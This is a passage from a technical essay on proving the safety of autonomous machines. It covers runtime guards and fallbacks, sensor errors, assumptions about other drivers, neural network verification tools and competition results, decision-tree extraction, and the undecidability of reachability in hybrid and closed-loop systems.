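| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Looking further ahead made up for this, but the team found the right distance by trial and error, so the original proof does not cover it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports a similar gap in a project on grasping space debris. Runtime monitors detected the faults that researchers had injected, and also showed that requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

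All three violations at 0.5 seconds occurred when the robot could choose between two fallbacks, a faster one and a slower one with a larger recoverable set. The guard with two fallbacks stepped in 43 times, while the versions with a single fallback stepped in 86 times without a violation. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a guard can also become too complicated.

For a more realistic test, Jäger and colleagues had the robot driven by a neural network trained on recordings of a person steering it. The guard checked 0.6 seconds ahead. Excluding the start and end of the route, it intervened about once per run over three runs, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. Each check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, and the robot issues a command every 50 milliseconds, so the guard needs little computing time. Three runs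 on one track are too few to estimate how often it would intervene in everyday use.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2024 test of a different kind of guard on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. A human pilot stood in for the unverified controller and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The guard repeatedly simulated this turn from the aircraft's current state instead of storing a recoverable set. A state counted as recoverable if the simulated aircraft completed the turn within the limits.

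This guard blends the pilot's commands with those of the fallback instead of switching abruptly between them, and gives the fallback more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. The aircraft completed all 14 planned tests over five flights. It stayed within the altitude and airspace limits, but exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g. The guard had limited only the commanded g-force, and the aircraft overshot the command because its actuators were more complicated than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues also found that the guard began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, and that the aircraft bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit.

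### When the guard's sensors are wrong

The induction depends on the guard having correct information about the machine's state. A guard that reads the same faulty sensor as the complex controller may fail along with it. Cousot (2009) describes how one of an aircraft's data units began to produce very high, false values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The flight control computers pitched the nose down in response, to a maximum of about 8.5 degrees. The crew recovered within seconds, but the aircraft lost up to 650 feet. In the Safe-ROS prototype, the guard and the navigation software share a laser scanner and a computer, although Benjumea and colleagues want a final version to have separate ones.

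One remedy is to give the guard a separate, simpler way to detect obstacles. Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which the guard uses a conventional algorithm to find obstacles in laser-scanner data. Under stated conditions, it is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for detection to be certain, and this limits how fast the car may drive. The guard detects obstacles without identifying them, so its guarantee still depends on a working scanner but no longer on a neural network recognising the obstacle.

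Engineers can also allow for sensor error by assuming the worst state that fits the readings. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tried this in simulated traffic of about 65 delivery drones that had to stay 100 metres apart. The drones' satellite navigation gave positions that were wrong by up to 60 metres along each axis. A learned controller chose whether each drone should slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. They calculated the most dangerous positions and speeds that fitted the readings, then used them in two ways. Overriding the controller's choice when it failed a safety condition brought negligible improvement. Giving the controller the worst case as if it were the true situation, without overriding its choices, cut near-collisions by 90 percent.

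This result is evidence against one kind of guard more than against Simplex in general. The overriding filter looked only one second ahead, and when none of the three actions met its condition, it picked the least bad one. The Simplex proof requires a recoverable set, from which a safe action is always available, and this filter had none. But the method that worked best relies entirely on the learned controller to respond well, so the 90 percent reduction also comes without a proof.

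### When stopping is dangerous

Many guards can only stop the machine. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that stopping does not always make it safe, for example if it stops next to a hazard. A car that stops in a fast lane can cause a crash, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

A fallback does not have to stop the machine, however. The F-16's turns away at constant altitude, the delivery robot's keeps following the path, and the Boeing 777's secondary controller can fly the aircraft. A fallback needs a set of states in which it can keep the machine safe for as long as necessary. On a busy road, a car's fallback might have to drive slowly to the next exit. To do that it has to detect lanes, judge gaps and merge, so it begins to need the same complicated perception as the controller it is guarding. The approach works best where a simple action is safe almost everywhere, as it may be for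 a slow robot in an empty corridor.

### When the guard gets in the way

Engineers usually cannot compute the recoverable set exactly, so they use a smaller set to be safe. The guard therefore steps in earlier than necessary. Bansal and colleagues write that Perception Simplex can reduce performance substantially even when the neural networks make no mistakes, partly because its only response is a full stop. The delivery robot had the same trade-off. With the longest look-ahead, it never used the outer 30 centimetres or so that the rule allowed.

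Bansal and colleagues propose to reduce this drawback by having the guard and the complex software cooperate. When the software proposes an unsafe action, the guard sends back the limits that the action would break and requests another proposal. The guard imposes its own action only if the new proposal also fails the check. This keeps the guarantee, because every action still has to pass the same check before the car carries it out. The guard may also use lane positions from a neural network. Safety standards normally prohibit this, but Bansal and colleagues derive conditions under which they consider it acceptable. One condition is that errors in lane detection do not affect obstacle detection.

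A guard can also interfere with a machine's task by considering only its immediate safety. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most guards for cars focus on avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They do not check whether the car still has enough time or energy to reach its required stops. The survey boat's guard checks fuel, but only to make sure the boat can get home, so it would not stop a bad planner from wasting every trip.

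### What one car's proof assumes about the others

The safe gap of 40.4 metres assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If it brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. In the worst case the formula allows for, the rear car then needs 5 metres more than it has, and hits the front car at about 6 m/s, or 23 km/h. The rear car may still avoid the crash if it does better than the worst case. For example, if it brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, it stops with about 13 metres to spare.

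A designer could remove the assumption by treating every car in front as able to stop instantly. The required gap would then be 65.4 metres. If every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the required distance, a lane of traffic moving at 20 m/s would carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider such driving too defensive for normal traffic.

No choice of parameter values can guarantee that a car on the road is never hit, because a car with others close on all sides cannot stop them from driving into it. RSS therefore aims for a weaker guarantee, that the car never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. If every road user followed the rules and stayed within the assumptions, there would be no accidents.

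Which mistakes count as reasonable is as much a social question as a technical one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the response times and braking limits, with different values for wet or icy roads and for human and robotic drivers.

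## Simplifying neural network controllers

A guard can keep a machine safe whatever its neural network does, but it does not show that the network does its job well. Some machines also have no safe fallback. Engineers who want a proof about the network itself have to analyse the network as it is, make it easier to analyse, or replace it with something simpler.

A neural network is a long formula built from small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. In most networks that researchers have verified, this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(z) = max(0, z). If the total is positive, the unit is on and outputs the total unchanged, and if it is negative, the unit is off and outputs zero.

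In reinforcement learning, the network acts, usually in simulation, and a training program adjusts the network's weights so that actions with good results become more likely. Researchers call the resulting controller a policy.

### Why the cases multiply

If an engineer fixes which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear formula that standard tools can check quickly. But each unit that is on for some of the inputs considered and off for others may double the number of cases to check. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, a number with 91 digits.

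The combinations also mean nothing to a person. In the survey boat example, an engineer can recognise "fuel is low and the weather is bad" as a situation and group it with similar ones, but can't do the same with "units 12 and 207 are on".

Most combinations of on and off units never occur. Some units stay on or off for every input considered, and the others cannot switch independently because they all depend on the same five inputs. A single layer of 300 units, for example, can divide a five-dimensional input space into at most about 20 billion regions, though several layers in a row allow more.

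Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. An engineer can easily check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. But a method that could always quickly determine whether a counterexample exists could also be used to solve many other problems that no one knows how to solve quickly, such as timetabling and logic puzzles. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

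If they are right, every exact verifier will be slow on some networks. A particular network may still be easy to verify, and the result does not rule out fast methods that sometimes answer "unknown".

Verification problems can be easier in practice than the worst case suggests. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe networks that encode random logic puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no variables. Puzzles of this type are a standard example of an NP-complete problem, but four of the competing tools solved all 100 puzzles, with a limit of about 100 seconds per puzzle.

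### Bounding and splitting

A network with two units is enough to show how these tools work. Let

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, and suppose the specification is that y is at most 1.5.

Bound propagation carries ranges through the network, layer by layer. Here each unit outputs between 0 and 1, so the range for their sum, y, is 0 to 2. This over-approximation is too wide to prove the property. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but simple interval bounds do not account for both units receiving the same x.

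Splitting the inputs by the sign of x recovers the missing information:

| Range of x | relu(x) | relu(−x) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

In both halves y is at most 1, which proves the property. Two units have four on-off combinations, but a single split was enough to fix whether each unit was on or off.

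Branch-and-bound repeats this procedure on larger networks:

1. The tool computes bounds on the output for a region of inputs.
2. If the bounds satisfy the specification, that region is finished.
3. If they do not, the tool looks for an input in the region that violates the specification.
4. If it finds none, it splits the region in two, or splits one unit into an "on" case and an "off" case, and starts again on each part.

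In the worst case, the number of parts doubles with every round of splitting, so tighter bounds save a lot of work. A tool can tighten them by keeping each bound as a formula in x. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2, and relu(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. Adding the two formulas cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. The most successful verifier in the competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds of this kind with branch-and-bound and runs them on graphics processors.

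Katz and colleagues used a different exact method, which treats the network as a set of linear equations and splits a unit into separate cases only when it has to. They found their tool could ignore many units during a search. It proved, for example, that an ACAS Xu network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had verified only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

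### Copying the network into a decision tree

Instead of improving the verifier, engineers can replace the network with a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a network:

1. The program runs the current controller, which at first is the network itself, and records the states it reaches.
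2. The network labels each state with the action it would take there.
3. The program draws training examples from all the states collected so far, and favours those where a mistake would be expensive.
4. It trains a new tree on these examples and returns to the first step. At the end it keeps the best tree.

For the third step, let V(s) be the expected total reward when the network starts from state s, and Q(s, a) the expected total if it first takes action a and then continues as usual. The program gives each state the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over all actions. Suppose a controller is balancing a pole on a cart. When the pole is upright, the worst push might reduce the expected total from 100 to 98, a weight of 2. When the pole is about to fall, the worst push might reduce it from 100 to 10, a weight of 90. The second state therefore appears 45 times as often in the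 tree's training data.

An earlier imitation method ignored this information and produced trees about ten times as large. VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and matched the perfect scores of the original networks on three tasks, so they lost no measurable performance. What Bastani and colleagues could prove about each tree depended on how much they knew about the task:

| Task | What they proved | Limits of the proof |
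|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | The tree never misses the ball | The first check found a counterexample, and the researchers had to lengthen the paddle slightly |
| Pole on a cart | From a region of starting states, the pole returns to upright | It uses approximate equations of motion |
| Atari Pong | Small changes to the inputs do not change the action | It does not show that the tree wins, because the researchers had no equations for the game |

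In the simplified game, the court is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit up or down per step. Bastani and colleagues proved that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies after each return, so the proof covers the whole game. Because both the tree and the ball follow linear formulas in each case, a standard solver can check the claim as a finite set of inequalities. The researchers report that verification is orders of magnitude more scalable for their trees than for networks.

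These are small tasks, and the trees received the positions of the ball and paddle as numbers, not as an image. A tree that tested individual pixels would probably be far larger. Bastani and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most verification needs a model that uses such numbers anyway. As with the Gwendolen agents, however, the proof does not cover the perception software that supplies the numbers.

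*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are also not optimal in the trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that they can be too deep for a person to work through by hand, even though a computer can list the rule behind every action. VIPER only handles tasks with a fixed list of actions, such as left, right and stay, so it does not apply directly to controlling a steering angle.

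A short program could also replace a network, and it can use arithmetic and other operations that a plain tree lacks. Bastani and colleagues mention earlier work that generated such programs by imitation, but neural networks outperformed these programs even at balancing the pole. Later methods either need carefully designed building blocks or use large language models to explain what a network has learned.

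### Making the network itself easier to check

Pruning removes weights or whole units from a network, sometimes without changing its output. If x is between −1 and 1, the unit relu(x − 2) is always off, so an engineer can delete it. The unit relu(x + 2) is always on, so the engineer can replace it with x + 2. The smaller network gives exactly the same output for every input in that range, so any proof about one network's outputs over that range also holds for the other.

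Removing a small but active weight changes the output. Suppose the weight is 0.01, its input lies between −1 and 1, and the unit's output has a weight of 3 in the final sum. Deleting the weight shifts the unit's total by at most 0.01. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the final output changes by at most 0.03. These bounds add up over thousands of deleted weights and multiply through several layers, so they soon become too loose to be useful. Installing the pruned network and verifying it directly is usually simpler. Pruning also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of cases to check, because a unit with half its weights missing can still switch on and off.

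Training can deal with the switching more directly. While it adjusts the weights, the training program can compute bounds on the outputs for a whole range of similar inputs and penalise the network when they are wide. This favours weights that leave few units undecided. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained with a method of this kind to classify small photographs into ten categories. The specification requires that an image keep its correct label when every pixel value changes by up to a given amount, in steps of 1/255:

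| Allowed change (steps) | Network | Correct on ordinary images | Correct, with proof | No answer after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training for the larger change lowered the standard network's ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. With the smaller change, the wider network classified more images correctly, but more than twice as many questions went unanswered. These networks are not controllers, but they show a conflict relevant to the third premise, that engineers can cut complexity without losing what the task needs.

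The same report describes ReluSplitter, a tool that does the reverse by rewriting a network so that more units are undecided but the outputs stay the same. For instance, x + 2 equals relu(x) − relu(−x) + 2, which has two units that switch at zero, where the original had none. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on both the function and how the network computes it.

### Merging units for the sake of the proof

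Engineers can also leave the controller alone and verify a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. Take

y = relu(2x₁ − x₂) + relu(1.8x₁ − 1.1x₂)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. Since the inputs are never negative, using the larger of the two weights for each input can only raise the totals. One merged unit can therefore stand in for both:

y ≤ 2 relu(2x₁ − x₂)

The right-hand side is at most 4, so analysing one merged unit instead of two is enough to prove that y never exceeds 4.5. It is not enough to prove that y never exceeds 3.9, although the true maximum is 3.8. In that case the tool separates the units again and repeats the check, as model checkers do with merged states. To prove a lower limit on y, the tool has to use the smaller weights instead.

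Merging units does not affect the controller's performance, because the merged network never runs on the machine. The saving depends on the units being similar. If their weights differ widely, the merged network overstates the worst case so much that the tool has to undo most of the merges.

### Distilling into a Markov model

The techniques so far deal with the controller, but *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) describes a way to simplify the controller and its surroundings together. A training program learns to sort continuous states into a finite set of discrete ones, estimates the probabilities of moving between them, and learns a policy that acts on them. Engineers can then use a probabilistic model checker on the result, much as they would for the survey boat, and a mathematical bound limits how far results from the model can differ from those of the real environment. The paper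 reports that the method is up to ten times as fast as its predecessor, and that the distilled policies performed as well as the originals and sometimes better.

How useful the result is depends on the error bound. If the model gives a crash probability of 2 percent and could be wrong by 3 percentage points, the true probability is at most 5 percent. If it could be wrong by 40 points, the true probability could be as high as 42 percent, so the check is of little use. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, writes that current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume that the data do not change or that the robot has already explored everywhere. For example, a delivery robot might train in a warehouse's main corridor and later discover a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never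 encountered the forklifts that use it.

### When a proof about the copy covers the machine

The fourth premise is that the proof holds for the machine that actually runs. Engineers can satisfy it by installing the simplified controller, or they can keep the original, bound how much the two controllers differ, and account for that difference in the proof.

| Technique | What engineers verify | What the machine may run |
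|---|---|---|
| Decision tree or program | The tree or program | The tree or program |
| Deleting units that are always off | The smaller network | Either network, if inputs stay in the range considered |
| Deleting small weights | The pruned network | The pruned network, or the original with a bound on the difference |
| Training for decided units | The trained network | The same network |
| Merging units | A pessimistic smaller network | The original network |
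| Distilling into a Markov model | The model | The policy to which the error bound applies |

Even if a tree's scores match the original network's, a proof about the tree may not hold for the network. Suppose the two agree in 99.9 percent of states, and the machine makes 1,000 decisions per trip. If the disagreements are independent, each trip has a 63 percent chance of at least one, and the proof doesn't cover what the network does at that moment. Engineers also can't always treat a disagreement as a small error. If the only choices are left and right, two controllers that disagree do opposite things.

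For a continuous command such as a steering angle, bounding the difference between the network and a simple formula is more practical. Suppose engineers prove that the vehicle is safe under the formula with any extra error of up to half a degree. If the network never differs from the formula by more than that, the vehicle is also safe under the network.

One benchmark in the 2026 competition checks a bound of this kind. The network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, and researchers had approximated it with linear formulas, each for its own range of positions and headings. The benchmark tests whether the network stays within a given margin of the formula. It does in 59 of 60 cases, but in the remaining case it exceeds the margin, so a proof based on that formula would need a wider one. To keep the problem small, the researchers had attached an image generator to the controller,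 which left only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scenery. The result therefore covers only images that this generator can produce, not everything a real camera might see.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition, held every year since 2020, measures how much neural network controllers still need to be simplified. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 benchmarks.

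The main track had 3,373 questions, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a tool that researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. The table shows some of the winner's results. Parameters are the weights and constants set during training.

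| Benchmark | Parameters | Questions | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 80 | 80 |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 12 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |

The original verification times for ACAS Xu ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all 186 questions, each within a limit of just under two minutes.

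The results also confirm that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, and the winner answered every question about it. The quadrotor benchmark's network has only 275 parameters, but no tool outside the top two solved more than nine of the 80 questions about it. Its specification is much more demanding, because the controller must bring the quadrotor closer to its target from every state in a region, whereas the VGG-16 questions concern slight changes to particular photographs.

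For the quadrotor and the safety certificates, the researchers built a model of the machine's motion into the network, so one check covers both the controller and its effect on that motion. Most of the other questions concern a single output for a limited set of inputs.

A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. Ladner and colleagues list 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Some answers are hard to confirm. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than the winner. ACT received full points because no other tool found a counterexample. However, the benchmark's proposers had already removed most questions with known counterexamples, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

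Rounding can also lead tools to contradict each other. In a cruise-control benchmark with 50 questions, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one question received both answers. Under the rules, a counterexample that misses the limit by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but does not count against a tool that reported a proof. A designer can avoid such disputes by requiring a safety margin larger than any rounding error. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

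### Policies that learn from trial and error

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) separates checks of a single decision from checks of many decisions in a row. Tools for single decisions are the most mature. They can show, for example, that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never chooses to drive forward, even if its sensor readings are slightly off. On small control tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft, methods based on bound propagation consistently beat exact solvers as the number of questions grew.

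Some tools look for the whole region of inputs where a policy chooses badly, so that engineers know where to retrain it or add a guard. Finding that region exactly took 6,352 seconds for one collision-avoidance network. An approximate method called PREMAP found 91 percent of it in 13 seconds, without including any safe inputs. Because PREMAP missed the other 9 percent, engineers can't use its result to prove that the policy is safe everywhere else.

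Checks over many steps are much less developed, and Marzari and colleagues note that they still lack standard benchmarks. A policy can tolerate sensor noise at each step and still drift into danger as small errors accumulate. Policies with memory are harder to check because their next action also depends on what happened earlier. A tool has to work out which memory states the policy could actually reach, or it may report failures that could never occur.

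In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) build verification into the search for a policy. Their program looks for network weights that work in a small set of simulated scenarios, then tests the policy on randomly drawn ones. If the policy fails, the program adds the failures to its set and resumes the search. It stops after well over 1,000 consecutive passes. According to the paper, this guarantees with 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of scenarios lead to a violation.

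This method treats the network as a black box, so the number of undecided units does not matter. Curcio and colleagues tested it on standard simulated bodies that have to move forward without falling. On the hardest, a humanoid, their policy had a guaranteed score, in the sense above, of 12,240, while the best average score among ten other methods was 11,888. On a four-legged body, its guaranteed score was 6,505, while the best average was 10,133. The comparison favours the other methods, because a high average is easier to achieve than a high minimum, but the gap on the four-legged body is large enough to suggest a real loss of performance.

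They also ran the same safety check on 25 ready-made policies from a public collection, and only six passed. But the check takes a lot of computing. Producing the humanoid policy took about 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, equivalent to nearly 11,000 hours on one. Ordinary methods needed 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

The guarantee is also weaker than a proof. Curcio and colleagues say that the humanoid never falls, but a policy that fell in one run out of 200 would satisfy the stated bound. The program may also test many candidates before one passes. If each unsafe candidate has a 1 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is almost 10 percent. The bound applies only to the simulator and to scenarios drawn the same way as the test scenarios. Curcio and colleagues plan to try the policies on physical robots.

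### How far this is from the networks in robots and cars

General-purpose robot controllers are much larger than the control networks in the competition. OpenVLA, an openly available model from 2024 that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements, has about 7 billion parameters. That is roughly 50 times as many as VGG-16 and 500,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

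One competition benchmark relevant to cars also has small inputs. It uses a cut-down version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. A one-megapixel camera produces about 370 times as many pixels, and a driverless car has several cameras. The benchmark tests only whether the detector still finds an object when the image changes slightly, not whether it finds every pedestrian.

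Networks can be hard to verify for reasons other than size. Most tools failed on the quadrotor benchmark, which has only 275 parameters. Large robot models usually use transformers, which multiply internal values together and consider a varying length of history. Marzari and colleagues point out that this breaks an assumption many verifiers make, that a network is linear once it is known which units are on. They list verifying such models as an open problem.

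In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe a deeper conflict with the third premise. They cite the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods that improve with more data and computing power tend to outperform those that rely on built-in human knowledge. In their view, the growing complexity that made household robots and driverless cars viable also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them. VIPER's trees matched the original networks on tasks with a handful of numerical inputs, but nobody has shown that a tree of similar size could fold laundry from camera images. An engineer who needs that ability today has to keep the large network and get assurance another way, for instance from a guard that does not depend on the network's internal structure.

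## When the physics is harder to verify than the controller

In a closed loop, some of the difficulty of verification comes from the machine's motion, and simplifying the controller does not reduce that part. Premise 2 leaves out this source of difficulty and includes only the controller's complexity.

### How errors grow from step to step

Reachability analysis of a closed loop usually works one time step at a time. From the set of starting states, a tool computes an enclosure, a set with a simple shape that contains every state the system can reach one step later, and possibly some it can't. The tool then uses that enclosure as the starting set for the next step. A safety proof holds up to the last step computed, called the horizon.

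Suppose a boat has to hold its position at a mark, with rocks 3 metres to the east and west. Let x be its distance east of the mark in metres. At each step the controller moves the boat halfway back to the mark, so the command is u = −0.5x and the new position is x + u. The boat starts between 1 and 2 metres east of the mark.

A crude tool works out the range of the command from the range of positions, then adds the two ranges as if they were unrelated:

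| Step | True range of positions | Range of the last command | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | None | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −1 to −0.5 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 0 | −0.75 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −0.75 to 0.375 | −1.5 to 1.875 |

The 0 in step 1 comes from pairing a boat at 1 metre with the command for a boat at 2 metres, which cannot happen. The true range halves at every step, but the enclosure widens by 50%. By step 5 the enclosure extends from −3.75 to about 3.84 metres, beyond the rocks on both sides, even though the real boat is within 7 centimetres of the mark.

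This controller is a single multiplication, so it can hardly be simplified further. A better tool solves the problem by keeping the formula x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which gives the exact range at every step.

Keeping formulas is harder when the motion is nonlinear. Suppose a current also pushes the boat 0.1x² metres east at each step, so that the new position is 0.5x + 0.1x². A tool that works with linear formulas has to replace the curve x² with one straight line below it and another above it. For x between 1 and 2, it can use the lines 3x − 2.25 and 3x − 2. The enclosure then runs from 0.575 to 1.4, while the true range is 0.6 to 1.4. If the tool splits the starting range at 1.5 and fits new lines to each half, the lower end rises to about 0.594, which cuts the error to a quarter of its earlier size. All of this error comes from the current, because the controller is linear.

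The shape of the enclosure also affects its accuracy. Many tools use boxes, which give each variable its own range. Suppose a boat's possible positions form a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square is 41 percent wider than the square. If the tool turns the previous box at every step and draws a new upright box around it, after eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the true set is back where it began. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. According to Manganaris and colleagues, it contributed to large errors in early tools for neural network controllers.

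Stopping at a short horizon limits these errors but leaves later steps unchecked. According to *VESPA* (2026), Bastani and colleagues proved their decision trees for balancing a pole correct for the first 10 steps. A new analysis confirmed that result but found unsafe states at later steps. According to the same paper, reachability analysis takes more effort as the number of state variables and the size of the policy grow. Premise 2 includes only policy size.

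### Questions that no method can always answer

Without a horizon, there may be no general method for answering the question. A hybrid system switches between discrete modes, such as "valve open" and "valve closed", and changes continuously within each mode. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, first presented in 1995, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved that reachability is undecidable even for very simple hybrid systems, meaning that no method can correctly determine, for every such system, whether it ever reaches a given state.

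Some of these systems contain only timers, and the controller follows a short list of rules such as "when timer A reads 4 seconds, set it to zero and go to mode 2". A general verification method exists if all the timers always run at normal speed, but not if the controller can pause and resume even one of them.

The proof makes the timers imitate a two-counter machine, the tiny kind of program that can carry out any computation. A counter can grow without limit and a clock cannot, so the proof stores the counter in ever finer fractions of a second. The number n corresponds to a clock reading of 2¹⁻ⁿ seconds, so 0 is 2 seconds, 1 is 1 second and 2 is half a second. Subtracting one from the counter means doubling the reading, which is what the stopwatch is for:

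1. Each clock returns to zero when it reaches 4 seconds. At the start of a 4-second round, the clock for the counter reads 0.5, which stands for 2.
2. After 3.5 seconds this clock returns to zero, and the controller starts the stopwatch from zero. At the end of the round, the stopwatch reads 0.5.
3. In the next round, the controller pauses the stopwatch for 3.5 seconds, until the clock returns to zero again, and then lets it run. At the end of the round it reads 1, which stands for 1.

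The controller then copies the reading back to the clock in a similar way. To add one, the system guesses half the current reading and checks the guess by doubling it.

The system needs only five clocks and a stopwatch, and every rule compares a reading with a fixed number. No method can always predict whether such a system enters a given mode, because that method could also predict whether any two-counter machine halts, which is impossible.

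Henzinger and colleagues also describe a class of systems for which a method always works. Each variable has to change at a rate within a fixed range, independently of the others, and the system has to reset a variable whenever its range of rates changes. In one of their examples, a water tank's level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. These rates meet the first condition, but a real tank breaks the second because it keeps its water when the valve turns. Other small changes can also put a system beyond the reach of any such method. *An undecidable problem for timed automata* (1999) shows that a system with ordinary clocks becomes undecidable if its rules may use the constants 1 and √2, instead of only whole numbers and fractions.

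Reachability can be undecidable even when the physics is simple. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) show this for a plant that only copies the controller's output into the next state, with a ReLU network as the controller that has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for decision trees with the simplest dynamics in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*. Replacing a network with a tree, as VIPER does, therefore does not make reachability over unlimited time decidable in general. The difficulty comes from unlimited repetition, since a single pass through a ReLU network can always be checked, given enough time. Schilling and Zimmermann add that with sufficiently complicated physics, the problem is undecidable even without a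 controller.

These results matter less for real machines than they may seem to, because the proofs rely on unlimited time and either unlimited precision or numbers of unlimited size. With a fixed number of steps, the decision-tree problem is solvable, though the known methods can take exponential time. Practical tools fix a time horizon, use enclosures and sometimes return "unknown".

### CLIPPER

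Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, a paper from September, tested how the difficulty divides between network and physics in practice. Verifiers for networks alone had become fast by combining bound propagation with branch-and-bound. Their tool, CLIPPER, extends this combination to the equations of motion:

1. It lays a grid over the possible states and bounds each nonlinear part of the equations, such as speed times the cosine of the heading.
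2. It replaces these bounds with two flat surfaces, one below and one above, like the lines around x² in the boat example. Network verifiers already work with bounds in this form.
3. It makes one copy of the network and the equations for each time step, links the copies in a chain, and passes bounds along it.
4. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem. It can split the range of a state variable at any step and fit tighter surfaces, or split a neuron's range, for instance into "on" and "off". It estimates how much each split would help and takes the best.

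By default, CLIPPER draws a box around the possible states after every step. Where the boxes are too loose, it expresses later states as linear formulas in the starting state, which avoids errors like those in the boat's table.

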